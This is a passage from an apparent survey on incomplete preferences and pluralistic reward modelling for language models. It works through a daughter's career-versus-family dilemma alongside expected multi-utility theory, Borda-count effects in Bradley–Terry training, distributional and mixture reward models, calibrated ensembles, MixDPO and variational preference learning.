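Going has the higher total at a weight of 0.6 and staying has the higher total at 0.4, so she prefers neither. With the small raise, going wins at every weight above about 0.48, but staying still wins below that, so the raise does not settle the choice. She prefers going with the raise to going without it, because it has the higher total at every weight. A single weight could not reproduce these judgments. With a work score of 11, going wins throughout the range, so she prefers to go.

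A version of going with a family score of 3 beats staying if its work score is above 4/w. At the lowest weight, 0.4, its work score must be above 10. Because the totals are linear in w, checking the two ends of the range is enough.

The other two rules are limiting cases of this one. If the range shrinks to a single point, the rule becomes an ordinary weighted sum. If the range runs from 0 to 1, one option is at least as good as another at every weight only when it is at least as good on both values, which is the Pareto comparison. The wider the range, the more freedom the person's values leave her. In the table, holding the job for a year is not ruled out, since neither going nor staying beats it at every weight in the range. That leaves open whether she may choose it, because it does not come first at any weight in the range.

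Some options are unranked because an option must win at every weight in the range to rank above another. Suppose the range instead reflected ignorance, with one correct weight between 0.4 and 0.6 that the daughter did not know. The natural method would be to average over the possible weights. If she considered them all equally likely, the average would be 0.5, going and staying would tie at 5.5, and the small raise would break the tie. A cautious person might instead compare the lowest total that each option could have. Staying would then win with 5.2 against 5.0, until a raise lifted going's work score above 8.5. Both methods rank every pair of options, even though they use the same range.

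Wang similarly distinguishes hard choices from robust optimization, an engineering method that guards against uncertainty about the weights and so assumes that a correct weighting exists. He argues that some choices would still be hard even if all experts in ethics agreed, with complete certainty, on which values matter and agreed that no precise set of weights is correct. He has also sketched an AI agent that would apply the unanimity rule to several reward models at once.

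### Utility theory without completeness

Economists arrived at the same structure by dropping expected utility theory's assumption that people have a preference between every two options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, acknowledged in 1944 that this assumption is open to doubt. They thought a theory without it would involve "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop one.

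*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory of this kind, using a single utility function that respects all of a person's preferences. If she prefers one gamble to another, the first has the higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two are equal. The function also ranks gambles when she neither prefers one nor is indifferent, and those rankings carry no information about her preferences. In the daughter's case, the total at w = 0.5 is such a function. It never contradicts a preference that holds across her whole range, but it ranks going with the small raise above staying, which she does not.

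Aumann (1964) later reported that one of the theorems in the paper was false as stated. It holds under stronger assumptions, one of which is that a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. The daughter's preferences meet that condition because the totals at 0.4 and 0.6 define them.

The single function still lost information, because anyone who knows only that function cannot tell which of its rankings are real preferences. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) solved this problem by replacing the function with a set of functions. A 2002 draft with the same title, under the pseudonym Manolo, sets out the result in full.

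The theorem is about lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities over a set of outcomes X. The notation p ≽ q means that the person considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q. The assumptions are as follows.

- X is a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies, and so does a range of sums of money that includes its upper and lower limits.
- The relation is reflexive and transitive. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r. Completeness is not required.
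- Independence holds. If p ≽ q, then a gamble between p and any third lottery r is at least as good as the same gamble with q in place of p.
- Continuity holds. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

Given a reflexive and transitive relation on such lotteries, independence and continuity hold if and only if there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

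p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under the lottery p. In other words, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every utility function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. The draft calls this an expected multi-utility representation. If the person's preferences happen to be complete, the set reduces to a single function and its rescaled versions, which is the classical result.

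A second theorem describes how far the preferences determine the set of functions. Adding constants to the functions, multiplying them by positive numbers or including blends of them does not change the preferences that the set represents. For the daughter, the weightings 0.4 and 0.6 alone represent the same preferences as the whole range between them.

The unanimity rule is therefore more than a convenient device, because anyone whose preferences meet the theorem's assumptions behaves as if she consulted a set of utility functions and required them all to agree. But the theorem does not establish where the functions come from. They need not be weighted sums of scores for work and family, and a person might satisfy the assumptions without having any values in mind.

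The 2002 draft gives two reasons why preferences may be incomplete. An individual may be indecisive, or the decision maker may really be several agents with different aims, such as a coalition, with one utility function for each member. The formula is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether the functions belong to one person or to many.

Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proved a stronger version of the result in which every function in the set is also a utility in Aumann's sense, so a strictly preferred option has a strictly higher value under each function. Leonetti (2025) answered a question that the 2004 article had left open, by showing that a related characterization fails when the set of outcomes is uncountable. Neither result affects a choice among a handful of answers.

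### A jury of permissible rankings

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, give a philosophical basis for using sets of weightings. They start from Rabinowicz's view that reason may permit either of two opposite preferences. Where several values matter, they argue, there is usually more than one admissible way to weigh them, and each admissible weighting produces a permissible ranking of the options. One option is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and two are equally good if every permissible ranking puts them level. If the permissible rankings differ on two options, those options are incommensurable, by which they mean unranked.

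They compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury that must be unanimous, and describe the rankings of a torn individual as "a group of somewhat conflicting 'jurors' in your head". The jury in the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues is made up of separate people and always produces a total, whereas a jury that must be unanimous may fail to reach a verdict.

Hájek and Rabinowicz add that being unranked is a matter of degree. In their example, Einstein and Bach are impossible to rank by genius. It is somewhat easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, who had a narrower range than Bach, and easier still to rank Einstein above Schumann. Einstein is a greater genius than Salieri. They measure the degree by the share of permissible rankings that put one option above the other, and call the first option "almost better" if that share is close to 1.

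If we count all the daughter's weights from 0.4 to 0.6 equally, going beats staying at half of them. The small raise increases the share to about 62 percent, and a work score of 9 increases it to 78 percent. Her hesitation therefore fades as the offer improves, which is more realistic than a sudden change from torn to certain. The shares are not probabilities that going is better, because on this account going is definitely not better until the share reaches 100 percent. The rankings also don't have to count equally. Hájek and Rabinowicz give more reasonable rankings more weight, though they admit that we would have to work backwards to these weights from the comparisons we already accept.

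### Sharp edges and bad chains

An obvious objection is that nobody could defend the exact limits of the range, or explain why the daughter could reasonably give work a weight of 0.4 but not 0.39. These limits affect the ranking. Going is unranked against staying when its work score is 9.9 but better when the score is 10.1, so a raise half the size of the one that made no difference earlier is now enough to make going better.

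Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that the set of permissible rankings can itself be vague. It may be indeterminate whether the lowest reasonable weight is 0.38, 0.42 or something in between. Going would then be definitely better than staying only if the work score were above about 10.5. The two options would be definitely unranked if it were below about 9.5, and scores in between would be borderline. This removes the sharp line at 10, although one could ask the same question about the new limits.

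The reply also brings their view closer to Broome's account of vagueness. Hájek and Rabinowicz accept that a defender of vagueness could adopt their model and treat each ranking as one way of making "better" precise. The defender would then say it is indeterminate which option is better in cases where Hájek and Rabinowicz say that neither is. They prefer their own reading because they think people are free to weigh values differently within limits, but they do not claim to have refuted the alternative. A developer would do the same calculation under either reading.

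Another objection is that a series of permissible choices can lead to a bad result. Suppose the firm offers the daughter the job with the small raise, and she decides to stay. A month later it offers the job again without the raise, and she accepts. Both choices were permissible because the options were unranked each time. But she ends up worse off at every weight than if she had accepted the first offer, as someone with a fixed weight of 0.5 would have done. Broome's puzzle about the student and the two routes to Britain has the same structure.

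One remedy is to forbid her to accept anything worse than an option she has already refused, so she would have to turn down the second offer. The drawback is that what she may do depends on her past choices, even if her circumstances are otherwise identical. An AI system that followed the rule would need a record of every option it had refused.

It might seem safer to let her act whenever an option is almost better, and to leave only the evenly balanced cases open. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that this can go wrong too. Suppose there are four options and three permissible rankings, which run from best to worst as follows:

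- 3, 2, 1, 4
- 2, 1, 4, 3
- 1, 4, 3, 2

Two of the three rankings put option 2 above option 1, two put 3 above 2, and two put 4 above 3. Someone who follows the majority at each step moves from 1 to 4, although all three rankings put 1 above 4. Longer chains allow larger majorities. With 101 options, one can construct 100 rankings so that 99 favour each step, while all 100 put the first option above the last.

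Hájek and Rabinowicz apply this result to a puzzle in population ethics. Derek Parfit described a sequence of ever larger populations, each with a slightly lower quality of life than the one before. Every step can look like an improvement, yet the sequence ends in an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. They suggest that some steps are only almost improvements, so the last population need not be better than the first.

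Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, ask what a person should do when one option is almost better than another. It seems plausible that we ought to choose an option if all permissible rankings but one favour it. But a person who follows this rule at every step will reach the end of the chain, whatever we say about which population is better. Arrhenius and Stefánsson still regard degrees of commensurability as an improvement on Parfit's own answer.

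This problem cannot arise in the daughter's example. It has only two values and a weighted sum at each point of the range, so an option that beats another at more than half of the weights also beats it at the middle weight of 0.5. Each step in a chain of majorities is therefore an improvement at 0.5, and the last option cannot be worse than the first at every weight. Chains like those Hájek and Rabinowicz describe need at least three values, or rankings with thresholds that no gain elsewhere can make up for. Reward models with many objectives could easily meet the first condition.

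### When a single reward is enough

The same axioms mark the limits of reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models on reward scores. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true.

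They consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern: completeness, transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, which requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Together, these four guarantee a utility function for whole histories.

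The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, lets us divide that utility into rewards for single steps. It requires that adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a fixed factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history then follows the rule u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t·h is the history h preceded by t, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. This axiom is less necessary for a reward model that scores a finished answer once, as a whole. The other four are still necessary if the model's scores are to represent someone's preferences over answers and gambles between them.

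Bowling and colleagues do not claim that people satisfy the axioms. They note that completeness can fail because being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana differs from having no preference at all, and they cite Chang on justice and mercy and Aumann's theory. The expected multi-utility theorem drops completeness and keeps the rest of the classical theory, with a somewhat stronger form of continuity, and it represents preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one.

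The independence axiom is also doubtful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it rules out goals that are sensitive to risk. Maurice Allais showed that many people violate it because they give extra weight to certain outcomes. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) add that living things often treat a need as a limit to respect rather than a quantity to maximize. For example, an animal may gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below some level, and no single reward can express that goal.

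To see why, suppose the daughter wants the highest expected work score she can get, provided that the expected family score is at least 5. Going fails this condition, so she prefers staying. But a coin toss between the two has an expected family score of exactly 5 and an expected work score of 6. Staying scores only 4 for work, so she prefers the toss. This violates independence, which implies that if she prefers staying to going, she cannot prefer a toss between them to staying. A condition on an expected score may seem strange for one person's decision about her father, but it is natural for a system that handles many cases, such as one that must keep its rate of dangerous answers below a limit.

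Allowing a range of weights does not solve this problem. It raises the work score at which the job beats staying with the father, but even at the lowest weight of 0.4, the job with a family score of 0 would win once its work score passed 14.5. No set of utility functions, however large, can represent the daughter's rule about expected family scores, because the multi-utility theorem also requires independence, which her rule violates.

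## Reward models that pool many raters

Reward models usually train on judgments pooled from many raters, without data on who gave each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns when the raters differ. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity, income and mood, and the criterion she applies.

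They write the value of answer a in hidden context z as u(a, z). For any fixed z, the rater picks the answer with the higher value, and a tie counts as half a vote for each. The hidden context varies from one judgment to the next, and the reward model receives only the percentage of votes each answer gets.

### Ranking by Borda count

One of their examples is a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Students from poor families need to know about the Pell Grant, a federal subsidy, but most of the customers who rate the chatbot are better off and would rather read about something else. Suppose the chatbot can give three answers. X explains how to pay tuition in instalments, Y explains the Pell Grant, and Z gives tips for campus visits. The table shows invented numbers for how much the better-off 60 percent of raters and the other 40 percent value each answer.

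| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (instalments) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Y (Pell Grant) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Z (campus visits) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 |

Y has the highest average value, because the minority gains a lot from it and the majority loses little. But a comparison records only which answer a rater prefers. Here 60 percent prefer X to Y, everyone prefers X to Z, and 40 percent prefer Y to Z. Adding the shares of raters who prefer each answer to its rivals gives 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for X, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 for Y, and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 for Z. This total is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point whenever a voter ranks it above a rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an average instead of a sum, which gives the same order.

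They prove that ordinary training ranks answers by Borda count. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to every score is zero, so for each answer a,

sum over c of sigmoid(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of p(a, c),

where c runs over the other answers and p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. In words, the model's predicted wins for each answer add up to its actual wins. Because a higher score always means more predicted wins, an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score.

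In the example, the best-fitting scores put X about 1.24 above Y, and Y about 0.31 above Z. The model predicts that 78 percent prefer X to Y, although only 60 percent do. It also predicts that 58 percent prefer Y to Z, although most raters prefer Z. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to talk about instalments, and poor students would be less likely to hear about the grant. By the same theorem, C, the answer about holding the job for a year, came out above A and B in the daughter's case because its Borda count is 1.23, against 1.00 for B and 0.77 for A.

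It is debatable whether average value would be a better guide. Averaging assumes that one person's 0.6 and another person's 1 are on the same scale, which comparisons cannot establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count typically gives less weight than an average to very high and very low values. This hurts the poor students, but it could protect everyone else from a small group with extreme preferences.

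A less defensible feature of Borda count is that the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers raters compare them with. Suppose the developer adds three answers about other aid for low-income students, which the better-off raters value at 0.4 and the others at 0.5. X now has a count of 1.6 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4, and Y has 0.8 + 3 × 1 = 3.8. Y moves ahead, although no rater has changed her mind about X or Y. Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 40 percent falsely ranked X below Z, X's original count would fall from 1.6 to 1.2. X would still win here, but the same lie could change the winner of a closer contest.

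Borda count does not always agree with the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which answer a is worth 10 in 60 percent of contexts and 0 in the rest, b is worth 3 in 90 percent and 1 in the rest, and c is always worth 2. Most judgments favour a over b, a over c and b over c, and the answers' average values of 6, 2.8 and 2 give the same order. But b beats a on Borda count, by 0.60 to 0.57, because b beats c in 90 percent of contexts and a beats c in only 60 percent.

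No algorithm can always recover the average value raters place on an answer from comparisons alone. For example, if one answer is worth 0 to everybody, a second might be worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, or 1 to half and −3 to the other half. The second answer's average is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, but the vote is 50/50 in both. Ordinary training does rank answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer independently, which is roughly what people assume when they treat disagreement as noise.

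### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a wide spread warns the developer of hidden context. In one version, the model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that a beats b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Training maximizes the probability of the raters' actual choices, as before.

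The researchers tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts for the two criteria differed so much that a model could infer which one applied. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite one, so they partly created the conflict that their method then found. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-deviation version of the method, the answers' share was 89 percent on helpfulness data alone, 77 percent on harmlessness data alone and 53 percent on the mixture.

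The predicted spread can also help a reward model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. Such a response may be both very helpful and very harmful. The researchers scored each response by the first percentile of its distribution, so a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets about −2.7, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about −0.2. They tested this on 187 pairs of a safe and a jailbroken response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the jailbroken response higher in 25 percent of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32 percent using its mean and in 13 percent using the first percentile. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts was 66 percent, against 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from the cautious scoring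 rule, which depends on the predicted spread. The rule penalizes any answer that some raters or criteria rate very badly, so on a divisive question it would tend to favour answers that nobody strongly objects to.

Hidden context can vary between people or within one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the same formula to describe a varied population, a mixture of objectives and the noise in one person's judgments. The formula would also fit a rater who thinks of ambition in one judgment and of her father in the next. Each value of the hidden context z gives a complete ranking of the answers, with ties allowed, so the formula describes a torn rater as someone who switches between complete rankings. If she keeps both considerations in mind and finds neither answer better, the formula can represent this only as a tie.

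The trained model retains less than this because it predicts each answer's distribution separately. It can show that raters value the Pell Grant answer very differently, but not that those who value it most value instalments least. An even split on one pair does not reveal the spread, since Φ(0) is 50 percent whatever the two deviations are. Only comparisons with other answers can show whether the raters of that pair were divided or indifferent.

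### Decisive scores for divided raters

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement between actual raters using the individual judgments behind two datasets previously released only with aggregated labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or a slight preference.

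Over 75 percent of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and most had little to do with deep values. Zhang and colleagues classified samples by hand, allowing several causes for each pair. Length was a cause in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous request was a cause in 20 and 22 percent, respectively. Disagreement over whether to comply with a request or refuse it accounted for about 5 percent in each dataset. Raters' errors or different reactions to mistakes also played a part. A model trained on these datasets to predict disagreement would mostly learn which answers divide raters because of their length or odd formatting.

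Standard reward models scored one answer well above the other even when raters disagreed. One model trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 scores placed the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when each answer had raters who strongly preferred it. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual judgment instead of the majority vote did not solve the problem.

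When raters split evenly between two answers, a reward model should score the answers equally, but only if it can fit that pair alone. For a new prompt, it has to extrapolate from patterns in other pairs. If most raters usually prefer fuller answers, for example, even a model trained on the share of votes each answer received may score the fuller answer clearly higher where these raters would split.

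Zhang and colleagues then measured how well models could detect divided pairs. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen one that raters agreed on. The single-score models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. The 2023 mean-and-deviation method reached 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted raters' preferences only 53 and 57 percent of the time.

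Their own version also gives each answer a mean and a deviation, but it uses more of what raters report. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two sampled scores as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. It also allows the scores of similar answers to rise and fall together. These changes raised the detection figures to 0.62 and 0.58 and restored preference accuracy to 66 and 68 percent. Another model, which predicted the distribution of 1-to-5 scores, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results beat chance, but the models would still miss many divided pairs.

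### Sorting raters into groups

A developer can train several reward models, each for a share of the raters, instead of one model with a spread of scores. This is a mixture of reward functions. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that needs data on which comparisons came from the same rater, but not on which group the rater belongs to.

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
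2. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a given reward model assigns to all her choices. Do this for every reward model, and put the rater in the group whose model gives the highest product.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons from its own group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
5. Estimate the reward that the language model's answers currently earn from each group's reward model, and find the group with the lowest.
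6. Train the language model for a round to increase that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Then return to step 5.

Steps 2 to 4 are a version of expectation–maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting mixtures. Suppose a rater has judged three pairs. One model gives her choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, whose product is about 0.34. The other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, whose product is 0.18. She joins the first group because its product is larger. Steps 5 and 6 apply an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, that a society should improve the position of whoever is worst off.

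Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. Such a model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares, so each group loses something compared with a language model trained for it alone. They prove a minimum for this loss. With two groups, the minimum is proportional to d(1 − η), where d is the distance between the groups' preferences and η is the share of the group in question. A group with 10 percent of the raters has a minimum nine times as high as a group with 90 percent. The result is less dramatic than its name, since any average of two different things must differ from at least one of them, but it shows that the minimum loss is larger for small groups and for groups with unusual preferences.

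They found the same pattern in experiments that used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and trained a single reward model on both. When the groups were the same size, the model correctly predicted one group's preferences 70 percent of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42 percent, worse than chance. The grouping algorithm sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds.

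They then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers to fifty prompts with the starting model's. For one pair of groups, the max-min model won 57.5 percent of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60 percent by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward from ten-to-one data won 55 and 45 percent. With so few prompts, the difference for the majority could easily be chance, but the difference for the minority is more convincing. The simulation had two clear-cut groups and the algorithm was told to look for two, whereas real raters may not divide so neatly. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about earlier pluralistic reward models, including this one and the 2023 method, which were tested on disagreements that researchers had designed.

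The max-min step also has a measurement problem. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so a developer could add a constant to every score in one group's model without worsening its fit. The group would then look better off, and step 5 might never select it. A developer must therefore choose a common zero and a common unit before "worst off" has a definite meaning. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way of combining models that takes less compute, also raises practical objections. It describes the max-min method as unstable to train, because the objectives compete, and compute-intensive, because it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning.

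Each component here stands for a group of people who share a reward function, and therefore a complete ranking of all answers. The algorithm assigns each rater to exactly one group. Suppose one group's model gives the career answer a 90 percent chance in every family dilemma, and the other group's model gives the family answer a 90 percent chance. If a rater chose career ten times and family ten times, her choices are equally likely under both models, but the algorithm must still put her in one of the groups.

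### Ensembles that reproduce the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, presents a method meant to produce a small ensemble of reward functions that disagree with each other as often as the raters do. The method needs only the percentage of raters who preferred each answer in a pair, so it doesn't require rater identities or groups.

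Let the ensemble contain k reward functions r₁ to r_k with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. Each function votes for whichever answer it scores higher. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, the ensemble's predicted share for y₁ is

p̂ = the sum of the weights α_j of all functions with r_j(x, y₁) > r_j(x, y₂).

If p* is the true share of raters who prefer y₁, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)², over prompts and pairs of answers from a base model, is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the typical error is about ten percentage points. In the daughter example, an ensemble can match the crowd's preferences exactly, but a single score cannot. One function has weight 0.5 and ranks the answers B, C, A, another has weight 0.23 and ranks them C, A, B, and a third has weight 0.27 and ranks them A, C, B.

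Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is hard, even for one prompt and with every percentage known exactly. A theorem in geometry shows that an ensemble for m answers needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 functions, or 46 for ten answers. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find such an ensemble in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The difficulty is that some tables of percentages cannot come from any mixture of rankings. If 70 percent preferred A to B, 70 percent B to C and 70 percent C to A, the shares would add up to 210 percent. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of those three preferences, so the total cannot exceed 200 percent. With many answers, there is no known quick test for all such contradictions. A fast method for finding ensembles would provide one, and would therefore also solve the problem of ordering the points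 of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards, which is known to be hard.

Approximate calibration takes far fewer functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any ε there is an ε-calibrated ensemble whose size grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of raters or answers. They draw k raters at random, where k is 1/(4ε) rounded up, and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. For a pair on which a share p of all raters prefers y₁, the expected squared error of the sample is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k) and therefore at most ε. Since draws meet this bound on average, at least one must meet it. For ε = 0.01, 25 functions are enough. This proves that the ensemble exists but doesn't provide a way to build it in practice, because nobody observes a rater's whole reward function.

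A calibrated ensemble could contain a function whose judgments are extreme. Halpern and colleagues give each function a disagreement score, the probability that it contradicts a random rater on a random pair. They prove that functions with very high scores can hold only a limited share of the weight, and that removing them worsens calibration by a limited amount. The guarantee is weak when raters are divided. In HelpSteer2, the majority side has 74 percent of the raters on average, so even the best function contradicts a random rater at least 26 percent of the time. At ε = 0.01, the lowest threshold the theorem allows is 2 × 0.26 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.82. A function that opposed the majority on every pair would score only 0.74, so it would not count as an outlier under the theorem.

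The method builds the ensemble one reward model at a time. The first model trains on the percentages instead of majority votes. Each later model trains to predict the observed share minus the ensemble's predicted share for each pair. After adding a model, the method recomputes all the weights to minimize the squared error. Each new model therefore mainly corrects the pairs that the earlier ones predicted worst.

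They tested ensembles of up to eight models, built on Meta's Llama-3-8B, on four datasets. Three contained human judgments, and the fourth used scores from other models. The benchmark was a perfect single reward function that always sides with the majority. On an evenly split pair, this function predicts 100 percent for one answer and has a squared error of 0.25. Ensembles of two to four models had lower errors than the benchmark on prompts outside their training data, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

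The benchmark is easier to beat than it may appear because it covers only functions that give an all-or-nothing verdict on each pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 50 percent for an even split and make no error there. Halpern and colleagues choose verdicts because, when the penalty for drifting is small, later training makes a language model give the higher-scoring answer almost every time. The test suggests that several language models could reflect a divided crowd better than one, but it does not show that an ensemble predicts percentages better than a single model's probabilities. Instead of training language models on the ensembles in these tests, they had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of fifty prompts and found that the rankings differed substantially.

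Halpern and colleagues regard a component as a coherent viewpoint that need not belong to any person or group, since people's preferences shift with context and raters with identical recorded traits often disagree. Each component still ranks all the answers to a prompt without ties, and the theory assumes that every rater has such a ranking too. Different mixtures can produce the same percentages, so the components need not match any views that raters hold. Halpern and colleagues also acknowledge that a mixture that matches raters' choices between pairs of answers may not match their choices among three or more. In the daughter's case, only 23 in a hundred raters like C best, but the same three percentages would fit a crowd in which half do.

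### Varying the strength of a preference

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case where raters agree about which answer is better but differ in how sharply they distinguish the two. It modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. DPO's loss is −log sigmoid(βΔr), where Δr is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and β is a fixed number that measures how strongly choices respond to a difference in reward.

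MixDPO replaces DPO's fixed β with a distribution and trains on the average probability, so the loss becomes −log E[sigmoid(βΔr)]. Training adjusts the distribution along with the language model. Imai and colleagues try lognormal and gamma distributions, which allow only positive values. If the distribution shrinks to a single value, MixDPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

Suppose half the judgments have β = 0.1 and half have β = 3. If the reward difference is 1, the average probability of choosing the better answer is about 74 percent. If the difference is 2, the average rises only to 77 percent, because the judgments with β = 0.1 are still almost random. A single β that gave 74 percent at a difference of 1 would give 89 percent at a difference of 2. The mixture can therefore represent a crowd in which some judgments stay close to a coin toss even when one answer is clearly better.

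MixDPO cannot represent a crowd with opposing preferences. Because its multiplier β is always positive, the sign of the reward difference Δr alone determines whether sigmoid(βΔr) is above or below one half. The components therefore differ only in how decisive they are, and all share the same complete ranking. If raters split evenly over the daughter's question, the model can only set Δr at or near zero, as a single score would. MixDPO takes its form from mixed logit, a family of models in economics that can approximate almost any pattern of varied preferences. Mixed logit can do this because the weights on an option's separate features can vary and even change sign, whereas MixDPO varies only β.

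Imai and colleagues report that MixDPO improved aggregate performance by 11.2 points over ordinary DPO with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On PRISM, a dataset with over 1,500 raters of varied backgrounds, they also measured the preference margin, the difference between the log-probabilities that the language model gives to the preferred and rejected answers. A larger margin means that the model favors the rater's chosen answer more strongly. MixDPO increased the average margin across demographic subgroups when each subgroup counted equally, and kept it about the same when each comparison counted equally. Since all of MixDPO's components rank answers the same way, a gain for one subgroup does not mean that the model has learned a ranking specific to it.

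## Reward models for an individual user

A personalized reward model gives the same answer different scores for different users, usually after learning from a few comparisons that each user made earlier. Score distributions, mixtures and ensembles instead describe raters collectively, and an algorithm that sorts raters into groups gives everyone in a group the same scores. The daughter with the job offer may already have compared answers to other questions about work and family, and a personalized model would use those choices to score the answers to her new question. If she is torn, some of those choices will favor work and others will favor family.

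### From past choices to a latent variable

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced the design that much later work tries to improve. They assume that each user has a latent variable z, a list of numbers that nobody observes and that stands for whatever shapes her preferences. The probability that she prefers A to B is then the Bradley–Terry formula with z added to each score:

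P(A preferred to B | z) = sigmoid(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

If z were known, this would be an ordinary reward model. Because z is unknown, the exact probability of a choice is an average over every possible z, which takes too much computation. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a neural network to approximate this calculation.

1. A language model converts each of the user's past comparisons into a pair of vectors, one for the answer she chose and one for the answer she rejected.
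2. An encoder combines the vectors from all her comparisons and returns a mean and a variance for z. These define a normal distribution, q(z | C), where C is her set of past comparisons.
3. The method draws a value of z from that distribution.
4. A decoder takes this z and the vector for a new answer, and returns the answer's score.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to maximize the following quantity, averaged over users and their comparisons:

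E[log P(her choice | z)] − KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z | C).

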